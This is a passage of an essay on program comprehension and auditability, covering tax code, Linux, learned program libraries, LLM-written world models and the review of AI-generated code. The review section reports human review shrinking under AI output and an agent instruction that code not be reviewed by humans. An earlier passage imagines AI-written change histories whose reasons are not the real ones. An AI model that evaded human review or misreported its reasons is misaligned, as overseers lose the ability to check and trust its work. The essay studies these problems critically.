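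Adding an undefined value to a defined one gives a defined result, but multiplying anything by an undefined value gives an undefined result. The reason, which readers could not see from the published rules, lies in the authority's old compiler. It turned each rule into two calculations with the same formula. One used the real amounts, and the other checked whether the result was defined, using 1 for every defined value and 0 for every undefined one. With one box filled in and one blank, adding gives 1 + 0 = 1, which means defined, while multiplying gives 1 × 0 = 0, which means undefined.

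M also rounds positive amounts by adding 0.50005 and dropping the fraction, so 2.49996 becomes 3, whereas ordinary rounding gives 2.

The other obstacle was missing code. Some calculations have to run the rules several times with different settings, such as to compare tax across years, and M couldn't express this. In 1995 the authority lacked the expertise to extend its own language, so it wrote the extra logic in C, a general-purpose language. The C code grew to 35,000 lines and read and changed the same variables as the rules. The authority kept it secret because it feared people might exploit security flaws in it.

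Merigoux and colleagues took over a year to work out what M's statements mean. At first they treated the authority's online tax simulator as a black box. They made up households, typed them in by hand and adjusted their account of M until it gave the same answers as the simulator. This won them enough credibility for the authority to let them into its offices, where they could read the compiler's source and the secret code but could not take any of it away.

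They then wrote a formal definition of M and used Coq, the proof checker that verified the busy beaver result, to prove that every well-formed calculation ends in a value or an error. They designed a companion language, M++, to replace the secret C code, and wrote Mlang, a new compiler for M and M++, in about 9,000 lines. The authority's lawyers build test households by hand every year. Mlang gave the right result on all 476 households the researchers could use, though the authority had not shared its tests for tax adjusted after an audit.

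Once the meaning was settled, a computer could shorten the code a person had to read. The complete calculation came to 656,020 instructions. Mlang reduced it to 553 for a household that reports only its marital status and two salaries and wants to know only its income tax. A person could study those 553 instructions in a day or two, but would learn only how the program treats the simplest households.

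This case counts against Naur's strictest claim, since outsiders did recover what a program does. But the published text was not enough. They also had a running copy to test, the compiler's source, and an authority willing to talk to them. Working out the meaning of the notation took a year. Passing the tests shows that Mlang agrees with the old system, so if that system applies the law incorrectly, Mlang will too. A reader who wants the reasons behind the rules still has to consult the tax code, which is about 3,500 pages long, and the people who turned it into M.

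The researchers expected Mlang to process all French tax returns within a few years. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the transition as still under way and a proof that the program correctly implements the tax law as still an aim. Merigoux has since helped to create Catala, a language in which programmers write each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements. The source text therefore includes some of the missing reasons, at least where the law states them.

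### The American master file

Notation is a problem for the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system dating from the 1960s. The system still ran on assembly language in 2016, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed old government systems. The IRS had general plans to replace it but no firm date. An earlier replacement had taken over some of the simplest returns in 2004, but the IRS later abandoned it for a second programme.

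Published manuals define every assembly language instruction exactly, but each instruction does very little, such as copying a number or adding two numbers. A tax rule that takes one line in M may take dozens of instructions, none of which refers to children or salaries. A reader has to reconstruct the rule from these instructions before checking whether it is right. Budgets and changes of plan also delayed the replacement, so its slow progress is only a rough sign of how hard the code is to understand.

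### How Linux stays maintainable

The Linux kernel is far larger than the French tax program, and people keep changing it successfully. It passed 40 million lines in 2025, counting comments and blank lines. One person reading at the speed of Hofmeister's programmers would need about thirty years, working full-time, to read it. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks. Nobody understands all of it, not even Linus Torvalds, who started it in 1991 and still decides what goes in.

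Module boundaries make much of this possible. When a text editor opens a document, it asks the kernel to read a file. A common layer in the kernel passes the request to whichever file system stores that file, using a standard table of operations such as "read" and "write". The author of a new file system has to supply those operations but mostly doesn't need to know about editors, and the editor's author doesn't need to know how the disk is organised. If a thousand components deal only with a common layer, there are a thousand connections to check, instead of 499,500 possible connections between pairs of components.

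The saving depends on people respecting the boundaries. Drivers run with the same privileges as the rest of the kernel, and because the kernel is written mainly in C, a faulty driver can overwrite memory that belongs to something else. A maintainer who assumes good faith can usually ignore this risk, but an auditor looking for sabotage has to account for it.

Stable interfaces let people keep using what they have learned. Kernel developers have a firm rule that a new version must not break programs that worked on the old one, so the editor's author can rely on "read" for decades. They make no such promise about interfaces inside the kernel. A developer who changes an internal interface is expected to update all the kernel code that uses it, which is feasible because that code is in one place.

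Tests reveal consequences that people didn't foresee. Machines build proposed changes for many kinds of hardware, run test programs, and send the kernel random sequences of requests to try to make it crash. A newcomer can learn from a failed test that she has broken something in a part of the code she has never read.

Recorded history helps people find the cause of a fault. Since 2005 the project has used Git, a program that Torvalds wrote to store every change with its author, its date and a message that should give the reason for it. Suppose a laptop stops waking from sleep after an update containing 16,000 changes. Git can pick the version halfway through for the user to test. If the laptop wakes, the fault came later, and otherwise it came earlier. Each test halves the range, so fourteen are enough to find the change responsible, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The message on that change may then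 give the reason for it, which is part of the knowledge that Naur thought only people could have.

A file in the Linux kernel's source lists each part's maintainers, their contact addresses, and whether the part is still actively supported. Developers send changes to these maintainers, who pass the ones they accept up to Torvalds, usually through other maintainers. He can't check every line, so he relies on knowing whose judgement to trust. The file also records when a part no longer has a maintainer. In 2021 the project marked its support for Itanium, an Intel processor that had failed commercially, as an "orphan", and it removed the code in version 6.7. In Naur's terms the code had died, and deleting it was roughly what he would have advised.

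Linux is a favourable case because many companies depend on it and pay engineers to work on it. Failed projects of similar size get much less attention. Linux's record shows that people can keep changing a huge system safely enough for most users, but not that they know everything it can do. Serious defects can go unnoticed in public code for years.

### What an outsider would inherit

Someone who had the kernel's files and complete history but could never contact its developers would have only part of each of these supports.

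| Support | In the text | In the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Module boundaries | Divisions between parts, and the calls across them | Reviewers who refuse a convenient shortcut |
| Stable interfaces | Definitions of what each call does | The promise to keep them, and someone to enforce it |
| Tests | Test programs and expected results | People who decide whether the program or the test is wrong |
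| Recorded history | Changes, dates and stated reasons | The habit of giving true reasons, and authors who answer questions |
| Named maintainers | Names in a file | People who know the part and accept responsibility for it |

The published text of the French rules lacked both a definition of the language it was written in and the code that ran it. The researchers got past this by persuading the authority to give them access.

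An AI system that builds software could quickly fill in the first column by dividing a program into modules, writing thousands of tests and attaching a fluent reason to every change. But a reason in the history helps only if it is the real reason for the change, and naming a maintainer is useless if that person has never worked on the code.

Agents, rather than people, might be able to fill the second column. They could refuse shortcuts across boundaries, keep interfaces stable and answer questions about old decisions if they had recorded them faithfully. If *Knowledge as Code* is right, agents with such records could do most of what Naur's programmers did from memory. One could test this by repeating the episode of the two compiler groups. One team would get an unfamiliar system with all its records, another would get the same system and records plus access to the builders, and both would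 make the same extensions. Experienced judges who didn't know which team wrote what could then count how often each team used the existing structure and how often it added a patch.

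## Program libraries learned by machine

A programmer who finds the same calculation in forty places can move it into one named function. Some program-writing systems do this with their own solutions, and the functions they collect form a learned library. Ruthenis's readable world model would be an enormous library of this kind, but most learned libraries so far are small enough to inspect.

### How DreamCoder learns functions

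Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, describe the best-known of these systems. It starts with a basic programming language and usually 100 to 200 tasks. Each task consists of a few examples, such as [1 2 3] becoming [2 4 6] and [4 3 4] becoming [8 6 8], and DreamCoder has to find a program that fits them. It works in a cycle of three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most promising ones first, and keeps up to five for each task.
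2. It looks for patterns that the solutions share, and adds the most useful ones to its library as functions.
3. It trains a neural network to guide the next search. The training material consists of tasks it has already solved and new tasks that it makes by running random programs built from the library. These random programs are the "dreams" in its name.

The second phase is harder than searching for repeated text. A program that doubles every number in a list and a program that subtracts 1 from every number both change the first item and then do the same to the rest. But the doubling or subtracting sits in the middle of each program, so DreamCoder has to rewrite both before they have a large piece in common. Each of these two programs has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. DreamCoder stores them in a graph where rewritings share their common parts, which takes about a million nodes and a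 few minutes. It then extracts a function that applies any given operation to every item in a list. Programmers have used this function, called `map`, for decades.

### The price of a function

DreamCoder needs a rule for deciding which patterns are worth adding. In simplified form, it looks for the library with the lowest value of

λ × (total size of the library's functions) + (total length of the programs, rewritten to use them).

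The number λ is the weight given to a symbol in the library relative to a symbol in a program. The full version measures a program's length by how improbable the program is under the library, and adds a small penalty for each function.

Suppose λ is 1, and five programs contain the same 12 symbols for reversing a list. Writing out the pattern each time takes 5 × 12 = 60 symbols. Defining it as a function takes 13 symbols, including its name, and each call takes 2, so the total is 13 + 5 × 2 = 23. If only one program used it, the function would need 15 symbols instead of 12, and DreamCoder would leave it out.

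Nothing in this sum rewards a good name or a concept that readers already have. Suppose that each of the five programs, after reversing its list, also adds 1 to the first item, which takes 4 more symbols. These are the total costs of four possible libraries:

| Functions in the library | Five programs | With a sixth that only reverses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 92 |
| Reverse | 43 | 45 |
| Reverse and add 1 to the first item | 27 | 39 |
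| Both | 30 | 32 |

With five programs, the library that compresses them best contains only the combined function, which has no name in English, and not plain reversing. With one more program, the best library contains both functions and defines the combined one by calling plain reversing. Compression can therefore separate out a concept that people use if the tasks are varied enough. This gives Ruthenis some support, though the combined function stays in the library too.

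### Whether compression finds human concepts

An earlier version of the paper, *DreamCoder* by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), gives many examples of what the libraries contained. DreamCoder learned around 20 functions from 109 tasks about lists of numbers. One, which programmers call `filter`, keeps the items that meet a condition. DreamCoder used it to define the maximum of a list, used the maximum to define the *n*th largest item, and sorted lists by finding the largest item, the second largest and so on. This is a slow way to sort, but the program takes only five function calls, and a reader who knows what the functions do can see why it works. The same program in the starting language takes 32 calls and is very hard to follow.

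DreamCoder learned functions for polygons, circles and spirals from drawing tasks, and functions for arches, staircases and bridges from building towers of blocks. The researchers also gave it numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, but no concept of a vector. After eight cycles it had found 93 percent of the laws and identities. It had also built functions for adding and multiplying vectors, and an inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. In another experiment it started with little more than recursion and a few list operations from 1959, and took about a year of processor time to rebuild much of the standard toolkit of functional programming.

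The examples show that compression can find concepts that people use. But the evidence that people can understand the libraries is that Ellis and colleagues recognised the functions. The main text describes no test with other readers, who might have found the functions much harder to understand.

The researchers also took the tasks from subjects that people had already organised. The physical laws came from revision sheets for American school and medical entrance exams, and the programming tasks resembled those in an introductory course. Revision sheets collect laws that are short when written with vectors and ratios, so a system built to shorten programs is likely to find vectors there. It is much less clear what it would find in the intuitions that worried Byrnes, for which nobody has a tidy theory.

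*Finding structure in logographic writing with library learning* (2024) compares learned functions with a list that experts had made independently. The researchers ran library learning on 6,596 simplified Chinese characters, starting from 34 basic operations, and got 1,805 new functions. They report that these resemble the radicals, the recurring components into which experts divide characters. To write 颢, for example, the system combined a function resembling 景 with one resembling 页, both components that a reader of Chinese would recognise. Comparison with an independent list is better evidence than inspection alone, but Chinese writing is a favourable case because its characters share many parts.

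People may not choose which functions to keep the way DreamCoder does. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), participants built 14 patterns from simple shapes and could save helpers for later. Many of the patterns extended earlier ones, and as the experiment went on, participants' collections came to include more of the finished patterns themselves. Someone who saves a pattern after using it once is guessing that it will be useful again. DreamCoder would not save that pattern, because its sum counts only programs that already exist.

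Researchers can also change the sum so that it favours familiar code. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, built a system called Librarian, which asks a language model for several ways of rewriting a group of Python programs around shared functions. It then keeps the version with the lowest

−log P(library) − Σ log P(program | library),

where a second language model supplies the probabilities, provided that the new programs pass at least as many tests as the old ones. An unusual construction is improbable and therefore expensive even if it is short. The researchers chose this measure partly because of code golf in the language Perl, where the shortest programs are notoriously incomprehensible.

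Four people judged 19 pairs of rewritten programs to test the measure against human judgement. The measure matched their preferences better than the alternatives did, though counting symbols was also a reasonable guide. But all four judges had co-written the paper, even if they didn't know the scores. They were told to give the most weight to whether functions could be reused, and to ignore comments and small differences in naming. The result therefore supports using the measure to judge design, but only weakly supports using it to judge what outsiders can read.

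### Faster compression with Stitch

DreamCoder's method of compression is slow because it has to consider so many rewritings. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced a faster one called Stitch. It begins with a blank pattern, which matches any piece of code, and fills in one part at a time. Filling in a part can never make the pattern match more places, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save. If it has already found a function that saves 37 symbols, and a half-finished pattern matches code totaling only 30 symbols, Stitch can skip every completion of that pattern because none could save more than 30.

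Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the older method and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries usually compressed programs as well as the older method's or better, but nobody judged whether the functions were clear. The older kind of method was still better at finding functions like `map`, which take another operation as an input.

Speed matters for Ruthenis's plan, because a method that takes hours on a hundred small programs could never compress a model of the world. But speed doesn't give functions meaningful names. Stitch numbers its functions, so a reader has to work out what `fn_42` does from its definition.

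### Names from a language model

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the paper that Dalrymple and colleagues cited, tries to solve this problem by having a language model document the library. Grand and colleagues considered documentation necessary because understanding DreamCoder's libraries could require knowing both the subject and lambda calculus, the notation DreamCoder writes programs in. Joshua Tenenbaum co-wrote both the *LILO* and DreamCoder papers, so this criticism comes partly from inside the DreamCoder project.

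LILO uses a language model and a systematic search to solve tasks, and Stitch to find shared functions. It then shows a language model each function with examples of its use, and asks for a name and a description. In a set of text-editing tasks, Stitch extracted this pattern as `fn_42`:

```
a or e or i or o or u
```

The model named one function `vowel_regex`. Later functions could then use "not `vowel_regex`" to match consonants, and the model gave one of them a name about replacing consonants. This is probably what Tan hoped language models would do for learned programs. The later name is slightly risky, because "not a vowel" also includes hyphens and digits, so the name is correct only if the text contains only letters.

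Grand and colleagues compared versions of the system on text editing, questions about simple scenes, and drawing. These are the average percentages of new tasks solved over three runs:

| Version | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, numbered functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, documented functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
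| Full LILO, with documentation and systematic search | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

The fair comparison for documentation is between the second and third rows. Documentation added almost 10 points in text editing and nothing in drawing. It added about 2 points in the scene tasks, but results there varied by more than that between runs. In text editing and drawing, the language model did worse with the library than without it, even when the library was documented. Full LILO did best, but its advantage over the third row came from adding the systematic search.

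These scores measure how well a language model can use the library. Names apparently matter to language models, as they did to Hofmeister's programmers, but the table can't show whether a person would understand the documented functions.

Grand and colleagues found unclear or wrong descriptions in the drawing library. The model named two polygon-drawing functions after their steps, moving and rotating in a loop, so a reader who saw only the names might not realise that they draw polygons. Another problem spread from one description to the next. The model correctly explained that one function increases an angle with each side it draws, but it gave a second function a similar explanation without making clear which angle it meant. It then wrongly described a third function as doubling a length that stays the same.

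The researchers think that errors like these may be why documentation didn't improve the drawing score. They chose the examples to illustrate the problem and didn't report how often such errors occur. The models that wrote the documentation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes.

One wrong description can mislead an auditor about every function that depends on it. Suppose one description in twenty is wrong and the errors are independent. If a function depends on ten others, the chance that all ten descriptions are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. LILO's errors weren't independent, because each description could influence the ones after it.

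*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) tests names more directly. The researchers take sets of logical rules and replace true names, such as "coauthors", with placeholders. They then ask several language models to suggest names and other models to rank the suggestions, which the researchers can check against the originals. An auditor would also want to catch names that are nearly right, like the one about consonants, which would require running the function on unusual cases.

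### Twenty thousand lemmas and one reuse

Learning what a function does is more worthwhile when many programs call it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two systems that use language models produce such functions. One system, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proved statements meant for use in later proofs. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but the language model received only 1,233 of them in its final, successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. When the researchers searched for lemmas by name, to allow for small edits, they found none in more than two solutions.

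The other system, from *TroVE* (2024), writes Python functions. On 3,201 mathematics questions, it learned only 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, a test for prime numbers (twice) and a test for perfect squares (once). When the researchers stopped the system from using its library and let it spend those attempts on new solutions, accuracy rose significantly in two of the four subjects they tested.

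The same three researchers tested LEGO-Prover with newer language models in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). GPT-4o mini copied a stored lemma word for word into 13 of its 189 successful proofs, so it could use the library, but it never used the same lemma in two proofs. With most of the models, LEGO-Prover beat a simpler method when both had the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computing, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both methods the same amount of computing.

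These results don't apply to DreamCoder or LILO, which add a function only if it compresses programs they have already written, whereas LEGO-Prover and TroVE prompt a language model to write code that might be useful later. The tasks may also have been unsuitable. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions have little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide.

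Reusable functions can also make programs quicker for people to check. *TroVE* reports one of the few experiments with human readers, in which six people judged whether programs had correctly answered questions about tables, using a sample of 100 examples. Compared with programs made only of basic operations, programs that used TroVE's reusable functions took 31 percent less time to check, while programs with helper functions written for a single problem took 20 percent more. Both kinds of function made people's judgements 13 to 14 percent more accurate.

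With six people, the exact percentages could easily be off, but the direction of the result is consistent with the experiment on the aliens' meals, where new concepts slowed people down.

More recent systems have reused more of what they learned. Librarian produced about ten functions for each group of 30 competition programs. On average, around five programs called each function, although 38 percent of the functions were used only once. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) reports that a library shared across problems worked better than a separate library for each problem, especially with more computing. The shared library also contained written advice from earlier attempts, so not all of the benefit came from functions.

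*SEAR* (2026) tested libraries of robot skills that agents extend from one task to the next. In the first half of one set of tasks, agents running on Anthropic's Opus used 202 different skills a total of 660 times, while agents running on other models used between 26 and 126 skills. Rare reuse is therefore not true of all language models, though most of what a library contained was still never used.

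### Readability as libraries grow

None of these studies compared how well people understood a small library and a large one from the same system. DreamCoder's list library had around 20 functions, which someone could study in an afternoon. The library of Chinese characters had 1,805 functions, which would take 30 hours to study at one minute each. A minute may not be enough, because 95 percent of those functions call other learned functions.

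Readers of these libraries therefore have to trace chains of definitions, as they would in Ruthenis's model. DreamCoder's sorting program calls a function that is four layers deep. Across DreamCoder's subjects, the depth of a library correlated with the share of tasks it solved (0.79), more strongly than the number of functions did. So building a more capable system seems to mean building a deeper library. A reader who already knows what "maximum" means can ignore the layers beneath it, but one who meets an unfamiliar function like "reverse and add 1 to the first item" has to read the definitions it depends on.

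The library may also change while somebody is learning it. LILO rebuilds its whole library in every cycle so it can discard functions that turned out to be poor choices. Many functions survive, but a reader who has learned the others has to learn their replacements. Digital's maintainers had the same difficulty when half of XCON's rules changed each year. A designer could keep functions stable, as Linux does with its external interfaces, and accept a somewhat longer library.

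Attempts to build shared libraries for larger programs have sometimes made the code longer. Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents to reorganise groups of related projects, some of which averaged more than 6,000 lines. In the twelve groups whose results they list, the reorganised code had between 1.2 and 9.1 times the description length of the original. One agent sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then rewrote the same code instead of calling it. A reader would have had to study both the library and the duplicate code, and check whether they did the same thing. The researchers used models from early 2025, and newer agents may be much better at reorganising code.

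The libraries in *SEAR* also include notes in ordinary language, which agents pass on along with the code. Between 83 and 93 percent of the control programs that Opus wrote with a library used names that appeared in inherited notes but not in matching programs written without a library. When the agents had to train neural networks to control robots, the library had only a handful of functions, but on one set of tasks the notes had a median length of 180,000 characters, or about two hours of reading. An auditor who read only the functions would miss most of what the agents had passed on, and she couldn't check the notes by running them.

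## Programs and world models written by language models

Stitch gives its functions numbers for names, so a reader who meets `fn_42` knows that she doesn't yet understand it. Language models learned to program from code that people wrote, and their programs come with ordinary names, standard idioms and tidy comments. Suppose that a library requires a guardian's signature for applicants under 16, and a language model writes this:

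```
def needs_guardian(applicant):
    return applicant.age <= 16
```

The function is as easy to read as a correct one, but `<=` means "less than or equal to", so it also requires a signature from sixteen-year-olds. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but a language model writes fluently whether or not it has the rule right, so readers can infer very little about correctness from good style.

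Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that programs written by language models might be "interpretable by default" because the models learned from human code. Such a program could be easy to read and still describe the world incorrectly.

### Forty-four situations in formal language

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested for this gap in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave language models plain-English descriptions of situations and asked for a formal world model of each one. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability of each result, and what each player would observe. A planning program could then use it to work out, for example, whether an action can be undone.

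The researchers wrote 44 scenarios. Ten were toy environments for testing their own scoring method, nine were games with known rules, eleven were practical situations such as sharing scarce resources, and fourteen involved local customs. Five language models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, produced 410 world models for the last three groups. Each world model went through three levels of check:

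- *Mechanical*: does it run, do its probabilities add up to one, and are its states and actions consistent?
- *Structural*: does it have the same states, actions and transitions as a reference model?
- *Semantic*: does it include what the scenario requires and leave out unsupported assumptions?

The games give the clearest results because the researchers had written a complete reference model for each. Their scoring program pairs up the players, states and actions of the two models, so different names don't matter. It follows both models for up to three moves and scores how much of their behaviour matches. Then

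coverage = match score ÷ the reference's score against itself,

precision = match score ÷ the generated model's score against itself,

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision).

Suppose the reference scores 10 against itself, the generated model scores 40 against itself, and the match between them is 8. Coverage is then 0.8 and precision is 0.2, so F1 is 0.32. The generated model reproduces most of the reference but also contains a lot of other material.

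Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical check, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 across the 134 was 0.366, and half scored below about 0.18. The most common fault was added structure. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 produced a model with four bid levels where the reference has two, although the scenario's rules forbid invented bids. The model grew to 101 states. A planner using it would be solving a different game, but a reader would see nothing wrong with a bid of 3 without going back to the description.

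All 27 of Opus 5's game models ran, but only one was exact. Llama 3.3, a much older model, wrote nine exact ones. Llama did worse on the practical situations, where only 17 of its 27 models passed the mechanical check, while all of Opus 5's did.

A low F1 doesn't always indicate a mistake, because two people can reasonably divide the same situation into states more coarsely or more finely, which lowers the score. Three of the ten toy models, which people had written by hand, scored only 0.68 to 0.78 although they passed every other check. When Djaffal and colleagues compared features more loosely on the same game models, the five language models averaged between 0.52 and 0.82. They also suspect that a game on which all five diverge from the reference has several sensible formalisations. So the 0.366 measures agreement with one particular reference model, and nobody knows how much of the disagreement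 is harmless.

The language models' output also varied when the same prompt was repeated. Each model got the prompt for every game three times, at the setting meant to minimise variation, and only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference all three times. An auditor who had approved one version would often have to audit the next from scratch.

In the practical situations, four of the five language models tended to leave things out. Omission is probably worse for a reader than added structure, because a reader can see and question an invented bid but has no line to question when a stakeholder is missing.

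For the scenarios about local customs, the researchers compared descriptions with and without the name of the country. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. When the label placed the events in India, the robot in Llama's world model could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the label referred to Native Americans in the United States, the world model contained a chain of 16 states. Neither model's text contains a stereotype. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there was only one sample for each label.

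The semantic check is the least developed. It passed all 135 game models, including those with invented bids, because it was a checklist that a program applied. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a review in which people would read only the scenario and mark each feature as required, plausible or forbidden, but they haven't run it. They caution that their benchmark is small, that the scoring misses differences after the third move, and that they didn't measure how the errors would affect a plan. No one tested whether a person reading the 101-state model would notice the extra bids.

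### World models learned from play

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that learns a game by writing a Python program that describes how the game works. When the world is a video game, another program can count a world model's wrong predictions. They tested the agent on gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares, and on task planning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the agent doesn't need a language model to run the finished program. A person can therefore inspect the program that makes the predictions, which is an advantage over asking a language model to predict what happens next.

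According to *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), searching for one large program doesn't work well beyond simple gridworlds. The system it describes instead has a language model write hundreds of small programs for the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One might be the rule that the player dies on touching a skull. Together the programs can come to more than 4,000 lines, which would take a little over six hours to read at the speed of Hofmeister's programmers.

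That reader still couldn't predict the game from the small programs alone. Each program *i* gives a probability *pᵢ* to every possible next state, and has a weight *θᵢ* that the system fits to its observations. The combined prediction is proportional to

*p*₁^θ₁ × *p*₂^θ₂ × *p*₃^θ₃ × …

Suppose one program gives the player an 80 percent chance of moving left and a 20 percent chance of standing still, while another gives 40 and 60 percent. If the programs' weights are 1 and 2, moving left gets 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 and standing still gets 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072, so the model predicts a 64 percent chance of moving left. With the weights swapped, the chance is 91 percent. As with Boomer's voting rules, each part is clear, but the prediction depends on how the parts combine.

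The names in these programs are more trustworthy than most. A separate program detects and labels the objects, so PoE-World doesn't have to infer from the pixels what a skull is, and the researchers corrected that program by hand for both games. This is Khripin's favourable case, where somebody can check a label's source. A world model of an economy would have few labels that could be checked this way.

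The researchers tested how well the system predicted the next frame and how well an agent played using its predictions. After a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and a little practice, the agent was the only one in the comparison to collect the key in Montezuma's Revenge. It still lost at Pong by about 12 points on average.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents OneLife, a system that learns from a single run through a survival game, without a goal or a score to guide it. It writes small "laws", each with a condition and an effect, and fits weights to them. Only the laws whose conditions hold contribute to a prediction, so a reader can explain a single prediction, such as a zombie moving left, while ignoring the other laws.

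Khan and colleagues tested accuracy in two ways. First, they had the model rank the true next state among false ones. Ranking it first scores 1, second ½ and fourth ¼, and the final score is the average. They also had the model generate the next state and measured how close it came to the real one. On the ranking test, OneLife did better than PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios.

Khan and colleagues say this kind of research aims for models that are "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans". *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise predicts that the approach will lead to interpretable agents, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes such code as something that can be "inspected, replayed, and verified independently". A computer can do the replaying and verifying, and these systems allow both. But the headline results measure prediction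 and play, and a model could do well at both without anyone understanding it. To help settle whether people understand these models, researchers could run a small experiment in which they give people an hour with OneLife's laws, change one law, and ask what will happen to the zombies.

These systems could also correct their errors by checking against a game they can observe. Most of the situations Djaffal and colleagues described allowed no such check, and a world model meant to rule out a catastrophe would have the same problem.

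### A company that doubled its output

Language models write faster than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers respond, in a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have gone into the product.

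The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review.

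| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. At the speed of Hofmeister's programmers, a 61-line change takes under six minutes to read, so the problem was the number of changes rather than the length of a typical one. A reviewer may read code carefully and have nothing to add, but it is hard to believe that the reviewers read twice as much with the same care.

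Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools.

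*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people often steer the AI agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't find it easier to keep up. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

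This evidence shows that people can read only so much and that organisations may respond by reading less, but not that AI-written code is hard to read. Even if every one of those pull requests had been clearer than anything a person would write, the number of reviewers would still have grown at most half as fast as needed.

How long a single change takes to get through review is slightly better evidence about readability, but the results are mixed. At He's company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author, with no more rounds of revision. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites, found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. Reviews might take longer because the code is harder to follow, because reviewers trust it less, or because it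 sits in a longer queue. Researchers would have to separate these explanations by giving reviewers unlabeled human and AI solutions to the same problem, with defects planted in both and the same time allowed for each.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is an extreme case of the same imbalance. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't neutral, but he reports the failures in detail.

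At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, while the programmers in Hofmeister's study read about eleven. Someone reading at the programmers' speed for all eleven days without sleeping would have covered about 170,000 lines, or about 22% of the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust now in Bun.

Sumner therefore focused his own reading on a few things, including the guide with Claude's instructions for translating each Zig pattern and a table of how long each piece of memory should stay in use. He watched the output for recurring problems and, when he found one, changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read a lot of the new code alongside the old.

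Machines did the rest of the checking. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find what was wrong with it. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner shows three of the bugs they caught, all in code that compiled and looked plausible.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old Zig program and the new Rust one. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code once the full set passed on every platform.

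Even so, the post on Bun's website lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and then didn't. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Simplified, one of them was:

```
Zig:   assert(add_file(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected)
```

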